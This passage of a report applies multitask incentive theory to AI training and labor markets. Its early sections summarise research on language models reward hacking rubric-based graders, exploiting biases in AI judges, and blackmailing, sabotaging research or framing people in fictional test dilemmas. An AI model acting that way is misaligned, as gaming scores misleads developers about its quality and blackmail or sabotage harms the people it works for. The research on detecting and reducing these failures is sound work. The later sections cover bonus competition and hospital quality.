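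Other work also finds that caution involves a trade-off. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the score accurate but limits how much the model can learn. It proposes guiding training toward kinds of answers for which the score is reliable instead. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a developer who uses such a penalty and trains a model almost to its optimum must give up some average reward to make bad outputs rarer.

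The clearest evidence on stopping early comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small open models to answer medical and science questions, using an AI grader that scored each answer against a checklist written for that question. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians. The model trained with a weak grader reached its best HealthBench score after 200 training steps. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, but the training score gave no sign that it was time to stop.

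With a stronger grader, the result on HealthBench improved until the end of training. Stopping at step 200 would have helped with the weaker grader but lost part of the gain with the stronger one. This agrees with the salesperson example, where a better measure of advice justified a higher commission on sales.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using stronger graders. They compared the model's answers when it could see the checklist with its answers when it couldn't. As training taught the model to meet the checklist unprompted, the two kinds of answer became more alike. In every run, the answers were most alike within 100 steps of the point when a panel of stronger graders scored the model highest. However, each setup had only one training run, so chance may have affected the timing.

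### AI graders as added measures

Developers may not need weak incentives if they can measure more of what they want, just as a rough customer survey helped the salesperson's employer. An AI grader can check each of a model's answers for accuracy, relevance and tone, while a supervisor cannot read every conversation an employee has with a customer.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how far this helps by giving the same answers and checklists, after training, to a panel of three leading models from different companies. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited items that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement or touched on the right topic without meeting it.

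A stronger grader cannot make up for what the checklist leaves out. The panel preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the starting model's on 85.8 percent of the questions when it used the checklists, but it preferred the starting model's on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

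The design of the checklists may explain this. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong, and about 90 percent of the checklists' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 percent went to checking that statements were true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the share of requirements the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

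This is close to what multitask theory predicts, though Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence on the checklists is correlational. The judges were also AI models, and the trained models were far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. Better measurement helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the stronger grader and by 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 with the stronger grader and by 1.65 with the weak one.

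Developers can also improve the checklists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a score adds up separate items, an answer can miss a critical one and make up the points on easier ones. One remedy is to group items so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every item in it. This resembles multiplying two scores to set a salesperson's pay. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some items at random at each training step, so the model never trains against the same list twice, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty checklists before training begins.

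Since the panel noticed the decline in quality when it had no checklist, a developer might train on such overall judgments instead. But a judge that detects problems in a finished model may be less reliable once a model is trained on its judgments. *RubricArmor* cites work in which models learned to exploit hidden biases in their AI judges. A biased supervisor creates the same problem in the theory of subjective bonuses, and an AI judge may face many more attempts to find its weaknesses.

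Where good tests exist, AI can also speed up the search for better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each of them and also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on larger models. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests for them already existed, so the results are weaker evidence about qualities that nobody knows how to score.

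### Training in the counterpart of intrinsic motivation

A firm has to find salespeople who care about customers, whereas a developer can try to train a model to behave well where no score applies. In Wang and Huang's terms, this training would lower λ without reducing the model's ability.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways of doing this at Anthropic. Their main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material.

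A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did better in a broader set of simulated audits than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test result but didn't reduce misconduct in the audits, so a developer who relied on the test would have overestimated the improvement, as a school would if it judged its teaching by an exam its teachers had drilled students for.

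Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Good behavior can thus carry over to situations the training did not cover, which a developer needs from an AI counterpart to intrinsic motivation.

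How widely it carries over is less certain. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over to new situations much better than others.

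Multitask theory also raises the question of whether trained-in values survive a strong reward for something else. The salesperson in the example cares about customers but still gives no advice when the commission reaches the full value of a sale. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this later training rewarded harmless behavior, so it did not conflict with the values. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game its score if the training encourages it.

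## Can a firm keep weak incentives when rivals compete for its workers?

A firm that pays its salespeople the efficient commission still has to keep them from leaving for rivals. Sandy Weill, a former chief executive of Citigroup, told the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis that Wall Street firms copied one another's pay because otherwise "the people are going to leave my place". If Weill was right, a bank's managers could know that its bonuses were too strong and still be unable to cut them.

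In the salesperson example, when a unit of advice is worth as much as a unit of selling, the joint surplus is highest at a reward rate of 0.5. A firm that pays 0.5 has more to share with its staff than a rival that pays 0.75, so it should be able to outbid the rival with a higher salary. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) show in *Bonus Culture* that competition does raise salaries and leave the reward rate alone when employers can see how good each worker is. It pushes up the rate itself when they cannot.

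### How hidden talent drives up the reward rate

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a worker's measured result is the sum of their talent and their effort on the measured task. Workers know their own talent, but employers do not. Talent does not change how tiring workers find effort or how much they care about the unmeasured task, so the efficient reward rate is the same for everyone.

Suppose a quarter of the salespeople in the example are talented, and each of them sells 1/6 of a unit more than the others for the same effort. Many firms compete to hire salespeople, so each firm has to pay its workers everything they produce. If firms could see who was talented, everyone would have a reward rate of 0.5, with a salary of 0.500 for the less talented and 0.583 for the talented.

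If a firm cannot observe talent, the less talented would all claim the higher salary, and the firm would lose 0.083 on each of them. It needs a contract that attracts only the talented. A high rate combined with a low salary does this, because a person who makes more sales gains more from every increase in the rate. Insurers similarly offer cheap policies that leave drivers to pay much of any claim, which appeal mainly to people who expect few accidents.

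To see how high the rate has to go, write S(α) for the joint surplus from a worker's effort at a reward rate of α. Let α* be the efficient rate, αₜ the talented workers' rate and g the talent gap. A less talented worker with the contract meant for them gets S(α*). A talented worker gets S(αₜ) + g. A less talented worker who took the talented workers' contract would get αₜg less than that, because they would make g fewer sales and miss the commission on them. Firms raise αₜ until pretending to be talented no longer pays:

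S(α*) = S(αₜ) + g − αₜg

Rearranging gives the equilibrium condition:

S(α*) − S(αₜ) = (1 − αₜ)g

The 1 is the value of a sale to the firm. The left-hand side is the surplus lost to the distorted effort. The right-hand side is the part of the talent gap's value that firms pay through the salary, which an impostor could collect. In the example, the two sides are equal at a rate of 0.75, where the left is 0.667 − 0.625 and the right is 0.25 × 1/6, both about 0.042.

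| | Less talented | Talented, if firms could see talent | Talented, when talent is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Salary | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| Effort on selling | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Effort on advice | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Total pay | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Pay minus burden of the work | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.792 |

The talented workers double their effort on selling and halve their advice. Their pay rises by a fifth, but the burden of their work rises by more, so they are worse off than if employers could recognize them. The less talented keep the efficient contract. Since only a quarter of the workforce has the distorted contract, the loss averages about 0.010 per worker.

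### Why one firm cannot go back alone

Suppose one firm tried to restore the efficient rate by offering everybody a rate of 0.5 and a salary of 0.521. It would break even if it attracted the usual mix of workers. But the offer would be worth only 0.771 to talented workers, after allowing for the burden of the work, and they can get 0.792 elsewhere. They would stay away, and the firm would lose 0.021 on each less talented worker it hired.

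A firm might instead keep two contracts and cut the talented workers' rate slightly, say from 0.75 to 0.74. Each talented worker would then divide their effort better, creating about 0.0033 of extra surplus. But their contract would also become more attractive to the less talented workers, so the firm would have to raise each of those workers' salaries by about 0.0017 to stop them from switching. With three less talented workers for every talented one, the raises would cost 0.0050 per talented worker, more than the firm gains.

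In this model, a firm can keep the efficient contract for most of its staff but not for the most talented quarter. Bénabou and Tirole explain that a firm that raises its bonuses to attract talented people ignores the harm to its rivals, which must either distort their own contracts too or end up with a less talented workforce.

### A single employer errs the other way

A firm that employed everybody would not have to bid for talent, so it would want to pay each worker as little as they would accept. It can pay less talented workers only enough to match their next best alternative, but a talented worker can always take the contract meant for them and earn extra commission by selling more. That extra commission equals the less talented workers' commission rate times the talent gap. The firm therefore sets their rate below the efficient level to reduce what it must pay talented workers, and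 gives talented workers the efficient rate.

In the example, the less talented workers' rate falls only from 0.5 to 0.458, and the loss is about 0.001 per worker, a twelfth of the loss under competition. *Costly Multidimensional Screening* (2021), a more general study of how firms sort people by their hidden traits, finds the same reversal. A single employer has to stop better workers from passing as worse ones, while competing employers have to stop worse workers from passing as better ones.

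Competition is not always the more harmful of the two. If q is the share of talented workers, k the strength of effort substitution (0.5 in the example) and U the value of a unit of advice, competition produces less total surplus than a single employer when

q/(2(1 − q)) + √(q/(1 − q)) < (k/(1 − k²)) × (U/g)

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.74 and the right-hand side is 4, so competition does much worse. It would do better if a unit of advice were worth less than about 0.19, because little would be lost when talented people neglected it. Competition is always better with a single task, and it is also better when the two tasks help each other.

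Total surplus does not show how the gains are split between employer and workers. The single employer keeps most of them, and its less talented workers are no better off than they would be elsewhere, so the comparison is a poor argument for letting employers agree not to compete.

### Between one employer and perfect competition

Most labor markets lie between a single employer and perfect competition. Bénabou and Tirole model this by putting two firms at opposite ends of a line and spreading the workers evenly along it. A worker loses utility in proportion to the distance traveled to a firm. This loss represents anything that makes people reluctant to change jobs, such as moving house or having skills that only one firm can use. Let t be the loss from traveling the whole line. When t is large, each firm is nearly the only employer for the workers close to it, and t = 0 is perfect competition.

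As t falls from a high level and competition increases, the less talented workers' rate rises toward the efficient level and total surplus grows. Surplus peaks at the value of t where both groups have the efficient contract. Below that value, the talented workers' rate rises above the efficient level and surplus shrinks. In the example, the talented workers' rate is about 0.61 when t is 0.05, provided that people's alternatives outside the two firms are poor enough, so even a modest reluctance to move would undo more than half of the distortion.

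As competition increases, workers gain or at least do not lose, but the gap between the talented and the rest widens and profits fall. Once competition has passed the level at which total welfare peaks, firms would therefore all benefit if the market became a little less competitive, though each would still gain by bidding for the others' best workers.

The peak is a single level of competition only because of how the model treats talent. Bannier, Feess and Packham (2014), in *Incentive schemes, private information and the double-edged role of competition for agents*, replace the unmeasured task with the risk that a high reward rate imposes on workers. They find the same pattern, with rates too low for the less able when competition is weak and too high for the more able when it is strong. But hidden talent causes no distortion over a whole range of intermediate levels of competition. Talent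 makes effort more productive in their model, so the efficient contracts for the two groups already differ, and over that range each group prefers its own contract.

### Capping bonuses

If no firm can cut its bonuses alone, a regulator might cap them at every firm. Bénabou and Tirole prove that a cap at the efficient rate can restore the full surplus under perfect competition. In the example, every firm would offer a rate of 0.5 and a salary of 0.521. This contract failed when one firm tried it alone, but under the cap no rival could offer a rate of 0.75.

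They write that such a cap benefits both groups of workers. This can't be right if the uncapped market was in a stable equilibrium, because if both groups gained, a firm could have attracted everyone by offering the capped contract on its own. In the example, the less talented workers gain 0.021 each and the talented lose 0.021 each. Total surplus rises because the less talented outnumber the talented three to one, but the talented, whom firms most want to hire, have good reason to oppose the cap.

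The result reverses if firms can attract talented workers in another way, such as by letting them sit on other companies' boards, take private clients or leave on easier terms. Suppose that a dollar spent on such a perk is worth 50 cents to a talented worker and 30 cents to anyone else. Without a cap, firms would not use the perk, because bonuses sort workers at a lower cost. Under a cap at 0.5, each firm would spend about 0.119 on perks for every talented worker, and half of that would be wasted. The average loss per worker would be 0.015 with the cap, compared with 0.010 without it.

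A small change in the numbers removes the problem. If the less talented valued a dollar of the perk at 40 cents instead of 30, it would be too poor at sorting people to be worth its cost, and the cap would work. The general condition for a harmful cap is that

(1 − λ_T)/(λ_T − λ_L) < (1 − q)/q

where λ_T and λ_L are the values of a dollar of perks to a talented and a less talented worker. Perks are most likely to replace bonuses when they waste little, when the two groups value them very differently, and when few workers are talented. Bénabou and Tirole also find that a small tax on total earnings always helps, since it makes it less profitable to pass as talented and at first distorts effort very little. When the European Union capped bankers' bonuses in 2014, it put the idea of a cap into practice.

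### How much depends on the assumptions

The result holds only if employers cannot see workers' talent. A salesperson's past record, references and a trial period all reveal something about it. Bénabou and Tirole reply that a new employer sees less of this evidence than the old one, especially where much of the work goes unmeasured, and that people's abilities and priorities change over a career. Some doubt about talent therefore remains. The distortion also shrinks more slowly than the talent gap. In the example, halving the gap lowers the talented workers' rate only from 0.75 to about 0.70.

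Large differences in talent can be harmless, though, if they affect how productive a person's effort is. An earlier section described a salesperson who makes two sales for every unit of effort. The efficient contract for this person pays the full value of each sale and no salary. An ordinary salesperson would get 0.5 from that contract and 0.667 from their own, so they would have no reason to pretend to be more talented, and firms would not have to distort their contracts. Bénabou and Tirole accept that their result fails when talents differ this much.

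An equilibrium also exists only if enough workers are less talented. The firm that considered cutting its top rate from 0.75 to 0.74 decided against it because it had three less talented workers for every talented one. With fewer than two, the cut would have raised its profit, so at most a third of salespeople can be talented. With half the talent gap, that limit falls to about 24 percent. Above the limit, some firm can always profit by changing its offer, and the only stable outcome is one in which firms choose their contracts at random. Bénabou and Tirole consider this implausible in a labor market and set the case aside.

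Bannier and colleagues show that this problem is less serious when one firm is more productive than the other. The less productive firm may then offer less able workers more than they produce, and an equilibrium can withstand offers that would break it under perfect competition. The equilibrium still fails if the firms are almost equally productive and able workers are common. Both models' predictions are clearest for markets where talent is scarce.

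The basic model also holds intrinsic motivation fixed, so a strong bonus does not change how much a salesperson cares about customers. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) showed how a reward can itself reduce motivation. When an employer knows more about a task than the worker does, offering to pay for it may reveal something that discourages the worker. If high bonuses made salespeople care less about advising customers in this way, competition would do more damage than the example suggests.

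The argument does not require intrinsic motivation. In an extension of *Bonus Culture*, the firm can measure both tasks, one less accurately than the other, and workers dislike risk. In the earlier example, the firm used a rough customer survey to pay 0.75 on sales and 0.5 on survey scores. If talented workers are better only at selling, competition raises their rates to about 0.91 and 0.55. The firm pays more for advice but gets less of it, 0.79 units instead of 0.83, because the reward for sales has risen faster. The loss on each talented worker is about 0.015, compared with 0.042 without the survey.

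The same reasoning may explain why firms make little use of deferred pay and of clauses that let them take back a bonus if a deal turns out badly. Each firm would like to use both more, but it would lose talented workers to rivals that paid mostly for this year's results.

The harm from competition also depends on workers differing in talent rather than in how much they care about the unmeasured task. When Bénabou and Tirole reverse this assumption, the harm disappears. A single employer then sets too high a reward rate in the contract meant for less motivated workers, so that more motivated workers won't choose it, while competing firms offer everyone the efficient rate. The harm that arises when banks compete for the most profitable traders therefore need not arise when hospitals compete for the kindest nurses.

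### Evidence on competition and bonus pay

Survey data on sales forces come closest to the example. Lo, Ghosh and Lafontaine surveyed 1,500 sales managers at large American manufacturers about the people they supervised. According to Bénabou and Tirole, more able salespeople were more likely to work for firms with higher commission rates, and firms in more competitive markets relied more on performance pay. Both findings fit the model, but this kind of survey cannot show what caused them.

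Studies of sudden changes in competition are better at separating cause from effect. Cuñat and Guadalupe found that in two episodes of American banking deregulation, variable pay rose and became more sensitive to performance, while fixed pay fell. A simple bidding war for talent would have raised fixed pay too. The fall fits the model, in which firms have to keep salaries low to put off the less talented. In another study, they found that foreign competition had the same two effects on American executives' pay and also raised the return to talent.

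Other studies link pay to the ease of changing jobs. Frydman followed top American executives from 1936 to 2003 and found that, from the 1970s, general management skills became more important than knowledge of one company. Executives with more general skills earned more and moved more often. Célérier and Vallée found that, among graduates of top French engineering schools, the extra pay from working in finance rose from 8 percent in 1983 to 30 percent in 2011. They attribute the whole increase to higher returns to talent. Variable pay made up a larger share of the more talented graduates' earnings. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), after the United Kingdom removed its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023, top managers' variable pay at UK banks rose relative to that at EU banks, with no gain in the UK banks' share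 values.

Several models explain why banks in particular might pay bonuses that hurt them. In *Competition, Bonuses, and Risk-taking in the Banking Industry* (Bannier, Feess and Packham, 2013), banks compete for managers whose talent they cannot see. The bonuses they offer encourage more risk than is good for society or even for the banks themselves, and both the bonuses and the excess risk grow with competition. Competition can therefore lead a bank to pay a bonus that lowers its own expected profit. But as Bannier, Feess and Packham later pointed out, the model leaves out any useful effort that bonuses encourage, so competition can never be too weak in it. *Competition for traders and risk* reaches a similar result for traders and adds that forcing banks to hold more capital does not reliably reduce the risks that top traders take.

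Banks may also pay bonuses for reasons unrelated to hidden talent. Thanassoulis (2011), in *The Case For Intervening In Bankers’ Pay*, argues that banks prefer bonuses to wages because bonuses make staff share the risk on the pay bill. In this account, competition for bankers is still harmful because a bank that bids for them makes its rivals more likely to default. Evidence that banks pay large bonuses, or that competition makes pay more costly, therefore cannot show which of these mechanisms is responsible.

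There is much better evidence on pay than on neglected work. Bénabou and Tirole cite an independent review of Barclays, which found that the bank's pay had tended to reward revenue over customers' interests and traced some of the problem to hiring in a highly competitive market. They also cite a 2013 survey, commissioned by a securities law firm, in which 26 percent of financial services professionals thought their firm's pay encouraged people to break the law or compromise their ethics. Neither source measures what would have happened with weaker competition. Deregulation and foreign trade can also make extra sales more valuable to a firm, and a higher reward rate might then be efficient.

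Bénabou and Tirole suggest a test, using only pay data, of whether a market has passed the point where more competition reduces the surplus. It probably has if stronger competition increases the share of earnings inequality that comes from performance pay. They think that top earners in the United States and Britain, especially in finance, fit this pattern. The test assumes that the model is right, so it cannot show that the surplus rises and then falls as competition increases.

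### What carries over to firms that use AI

A firm that uses AI still competes for workers, and the model still applies to them, including the salesperson who works with an AI assistant and the engineer who tunes a recommendation system. If rivals offer the best engineers large bonuses for raising clicks, a firm that wants to reward clicks only weakly may lose them. Engineers who receive large bonuses for clicks also have a reason to push the AI system harder toward clicks.

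The mechanism does not apply to an AI system that the firm owns. The system does not choose its employer, so the firm does not need high optimization pressure to attract it or to discourage less capable systems from applying. If competition forces a firm to train its AI harder on a measured result, it must be competition for something else, such as customers.

AI can also change the talent gap between human workers. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) cites evidence from customer support that AI assistance greatly raised novices' productivity but helped top performers much less. A narrower gap in measured results would weaken the pressure to raise bonuses. If AI instead widened the gap, the pressure would grow. Doubling the gap in the salesperson example raises the talented workers' rate from 0.75 to about 0.81.

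In Qiu and colleagues' own model, people compete on a performance score that they can raise through creative work, which needs expertise, or routine work, which AI makes more productive. Once AI is capable enough, everyone relies on routine work, and the score no longer shows who is talented. An employer could then no longer attract talent with a bonus tied to that score, so it would lose its reason to keep raising the bonus.

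Yet Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper rewards for top performers while scores still give some information about talent. Creative work counts toward the score in their model, unlike the salesperson's unmeasured advice, so a bigger prize encourages the work the employer wants. They tested the model on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Stronger contestants used about 50 percent more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine techniques. The contests took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the results support the claim that scores revealed talent when AI was weak but do not test what happens when AI is strong.

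## Do customers reward a firm that gives up measured results for unmeasured quality?

Customers can leave for a rival firm, even though an AI system cannot. A firm that pays employees less for making sales, or trains its AI system less hard to raise them, will probably sell less at first. It may make up the loss by giving better advice if customers notice the improvement and respond to it.

The salesperson example has so far assumed that the firm receives the full value of every unit of advice and that none of its sales come at another firm's expense. In a competitive market, customers may keep part of the value of good advice without paying for it, and a firm can increase its sales by taking customers from a rival.

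### Adding a rival to the example

The following extension of the example is this report's own and does not come from a published model. Two identical firms each employ one salesperson. A unit of selling and a unit of advice are still worth 1 each, but a firm recovers only a share φ (phi) of the value of its advice, for example through repeat business, and its customers keep the rest. Each unit of selling also transfers an extra k to the firm from its rival.

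One more unit of selling then brings the firm 1 + k and displaces half a unit of advice, which was worth 0.5φ to it. The best reward rate is therefore

α = 1 + k − 0.5φ

| Share of advice recovered (φ) | Gain from the rival per unit sold (k) | Best reward rate | Selling | Advice | Total surplus per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.625 |
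| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Total surplus includes customers' gains from advice but excludes k, which only moves money from one firm to the other. Either change alone lowers the surplus by about 0.042, but both together lower it by 0.167 and eliminate advice.

The last row assumes that firms never pay more for a sale than it is worth, because salespeople could profit by arranging sham sales if they did. Without this limit, each firm would raise the commission rate to 1.25, since a higher commission can't reduce advice any further once the salesperson has stopped giving it. The surplus would then fall to 0.469.

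Suppose φ is 0.5, k is 0.25, and one firm keeps its rate at 0.5 while its rival pays 1. The first firm and its salesperson together gain 0.333, and the rival and its salesperson gain 0.667. If the first firm raised its rate to 1, it and its salesperson would together gain 0.5. If the rival had also kept its rate at 0.5, the same raise would have increased their gain from 0.5 to 0.667. The improvement is 0.167 in both cases, so the firm's best rate does not depend on its rival's rate.

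When both firms pay a rate of 1, each side gains 0.5, the same as if both paid 0.5, so customers bear the whole loss from the higher rate. If the firms could agree on a common rate, they would choose 0.75. Each side would then gain 0.542, but the rate would still be higher than is best for customers, so an agreement would solve only part of the problem.

These results depend on several simplifications. Each sale takes the same amount from the rival however much the rival sells, and the share φ does not depend on how good the rival's advice is. The price is fixed, so a firm cannot charge more for better advice. The firms also do not compete for workers, though such competition could push the rate up further.

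The most important assumption is that sales effort attracts the rival's customers and advice does not. Suppose instead that the firm recovers the full value of its advice and that each unit of advice also gains it j from the rival. Its best rate becomes 0.5 + k − 0.5j. If j is twice k, the rate stays at 0.5, because a unit of selling displaces half a unit of advice. If j is more than twice k, competition pushes the rate below 0.5, and the reward for selling is too weak. Competition can therefore raise or lower the reward rate, depending on how strongly customers respond to advice relative to sales effort.

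### Does a rival's aggressive contract call for an aggressive reply?

A rival's contract can affect the contract a firm chooses if it changes what an extra sale is worth. Economists began to model this in the 1980s, including Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in a 1987 paper. In these models, owners first decide how to pay their managers, and the managers then compete. As Vroom explains in *Organizational Design and the Intensity of Rivalry* (2006), an owner may gain by rewarding something other than profit, because the contract changes how the rival behaves.

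If managers choose how much to produce, each owner wants an aggressive manager, whose high output leads the rival to produce less. When both owners hire aggressive managers, both earn less than if neither had. If managers choose prices, each owner wants a less aggressive manager, whose high price leads the rival to raise its price too.

For example, suppose the price is $100 minus the number of units that two firms sell, and production costs nothing. If both managers maximize profit, each sells about 33 units and each firm earns $1,111. Now let one owner add a bonus of $25 per unit and recover its cost through a lower salary. That manager sells 50 units and the rival cuts back to 25. Profits are then $1,250 and $625. If both owners offer bonuses, each does best to pay

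bonus = ($100 − rival's bonus) / 4

so both pay $20 and earn $800.

An owner whose rival pays no bonus should pay a $25 bonus, and one whose rival pays $20 should also pay $20. Owners should offer a slightly less aggressive contract when their rival's is more aggressive, because the rival's extra output lowers the price and makes each further sale worth less. When firms compete on price and demand is linear, an owner should instead respond to a more aggressive contract with a more aggressive one. But both owners then start with contracts that discourage their managers from competing aggressively.

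These models do not predict that when one firm strengthens its incentives, another firm will strengthen its own by more. They also contain no unmeasured task. In the example, customers gain from the aggressive contracts because the price falls from $33 to $20. If the work also included an unmeasured task, customers might lose more from lower quality than they gained from the lower price.

The strategic effect also requires rivals to know how a firm pays its managers, since they cannot respond to a secret contract. Vroom assumes they know, and cites an argument that contracts in the gasoline industry are observable. Rivals may find it harder to discover the bonuses of ordinary salespeople.

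Vroom's own model adds a choice between centralized and decentralized organization. In equilibrium, two otherwise identical firms may choose opposite designs. One decentralizes and pays its manager to beat the rival, while the other keeps central control and gives its manager a stake in the rival's success. Their combined profit can come close to the highest possible. Vroom compares them with General Electric and Westinghouse, long the two main American makers of turbine generators, which were organized very differently. In theory, then, a firm with weaker incentives can survive beside an aggressive one, but in this model customers pay higher prices as a result.

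A manager whose bonus depends on outperforming a competitor gains from harming that competitor as well as from doing well. Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025), in *Crushing the Competition*, studied more than 350,000 executive pay contracts at listed American companies between 2006 and 2021. The number of companies that tied executive pay directly to rivals' results rose from fewer than 200 in 2006 to more than 550 in 2017.

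The clauses are weaker than one would expect from these numbers. About 90 percent of performance goals were absolute, such as an earnings-per-share target. Among the companies that used relative goals in 2021, about 40 percent compared themselves only with a broad stock-market index, which an executive can hardly beat by taking a rival's customers. In simulations, Bongioanni and colleagues estimate that relative pay at its current strength raises total welfare by about 0.05 percent a year. Consumers gain about 0.1 percent, and profits fall by about as much. Greater emphasis on relative goals would roughly double the welfare gain. But the simulations hold products fixed, so they cannot show whether executives neglect quality to beat a rival.

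Ivars (2026), in *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets*, separates two effects of competition. When the same luck affects both firms, an owner should reward the manager for doing better than the rival, for the reason Holmström and Shavell gave in 1979. Whether effort is worth rewarding at all depends on the market. In a winner-take-all market, a more capable manager at the rival firm reduces the revenue an owner can expect from effort, so the owner may stop paying for it. The manager in this model only decides whether to work or shirk, so the result doesn't show how a manager would divide effort among tasks.

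### What buyers can see

The values of φ, k and j, which were assumed in the extended example, depend in practice largely on what customers can observe before they choose. In David Dranove and Mark Satterthwaite's 1992 model of competition among many sellers, consumers see both price and quality imperfectly, and better information about prices alone can leave them worse off. As buyers become more sensitive to price, sellers have more reason to cut it and less reason to spend on quality, so competition favors what buyers see best.

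If the price is fixed, as it can be for health care or car repairs that an insurer pays for, sellers have to compete on quality. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) studies this case. Several identical sellers each choose a level of quality, and higher quality costs more to provide. A buyer gets a noisy impression of each product and decides which to buy, if any.

In the best equilibrium for buyers, they choose the product that makes the best impression, provided that it is good enough. All the sellers offer the same quality, so buyers can't learn from the impressions which product is better. But choosing by impression gives each seller a reason to maintain quality.

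The model is easy to solve if a seller's chance of making the best impression equals its share of all the quality on offer, and the cost of quality is its square. Let p be the fixed price and n the number of sellers. If the others all offer quality q, a seller that offers q₁ earns on average

(p − q₁²) × q₁ / (q₁ + (n − 1)q)

The first part is the profit on each sale and the second is the chance of making one. Neither more nor less quality would raise this profit when every seller spends the following share of the price on quality:

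q²/p = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)

When two sellers compete, they spend 20 percent of the price on quality. With three sellers the share is 25 percent, and with five it is about 29 percent. The share never exceeds a third, however many sellers there are. If buyers could see quality perfectly, even two sellers would spend the whole price on it.

Now suppose that the product is worth its price only if the seller spends at least 22 percent of the price on quality. If three sellers compete, they spend that much anyway. If there are only two, buyers have to threaten to leave without buying when neither product makes a good enough impression. The threat raises spending on quality to 22 percent, but in this example buyers have to carry it out about 4 percent of the time. With a single seller, they have to carry it out about 35 percent of the time. A seller with more competitors gains less by cutting quality,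 so buyers can be less suspicious, which Wolitzky calls the trust effect.

If the product were worth buying only when its quality exceeded a third of its price, no trade would occur, however many sellers there were. Buyers' impressions would be too noisy for any seller to gain enough from providing that quality. Adding competitors helps only if those impressions are informative enough.

In Wolitzky's model, more competition brings better quality or more trade even though nobody measures quality accurately. This doesn't settle the worry about unmeasured work, because quality in the model is a single number. Whatever raises it also improves the buyer's impression, which is noisy but not distorted. A salesperson's advice, by contrast, may vary in both speed and soundness, and customers may be able to judge only the speed.

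In that case, more sellers would increase the reward for speed but not for soundness. If a salesperson who spends more time on one has less for the other, soundness would fall. Buyers could not prevent this by becoming harder to please, because rejecting anyone who made a poor impression would make speed matter even more. Competition would then have the same effect as a higher k.

In the model, a seller pays for quality only when it makes a sale. Wolitzky points out that if sellers must instead spend on quality in advance, for example on training, each additional competitor leaves them fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Quality would then eventually fall toward zero as the number of sellers grew.

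### English hospitals in the 1990s

English hospitals have faced two periods of competition, with different rules about prices and information about quality. In 1991 the government separated the public bodies that bought hospital care from the hospitals that provided it, and hospitals began competing for contracts. The buyers could negotiate prices and see waiting times, but they had little information about the quality of treatment. Death rates after heart attacks became public only in 1999.

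Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used those death rates to test how competition had affected care. They compared hospitals with many nearby competitors to hospitals with few. An earlier version of the paper (2003) counted competitors within 30 minutes' drive. They also compared the years when the government encouraged competition with the years when it did not. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for the next two years and then discouraged it.

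Where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more heart-attack patients died. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was at its peak. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology.

As multitask theory predicts, hospitals improved the result that buyers could see, while one they could not see got worse. Sicker patients in competitive areas are a less likely explanation, because the difference widened and narrowed with government policy.

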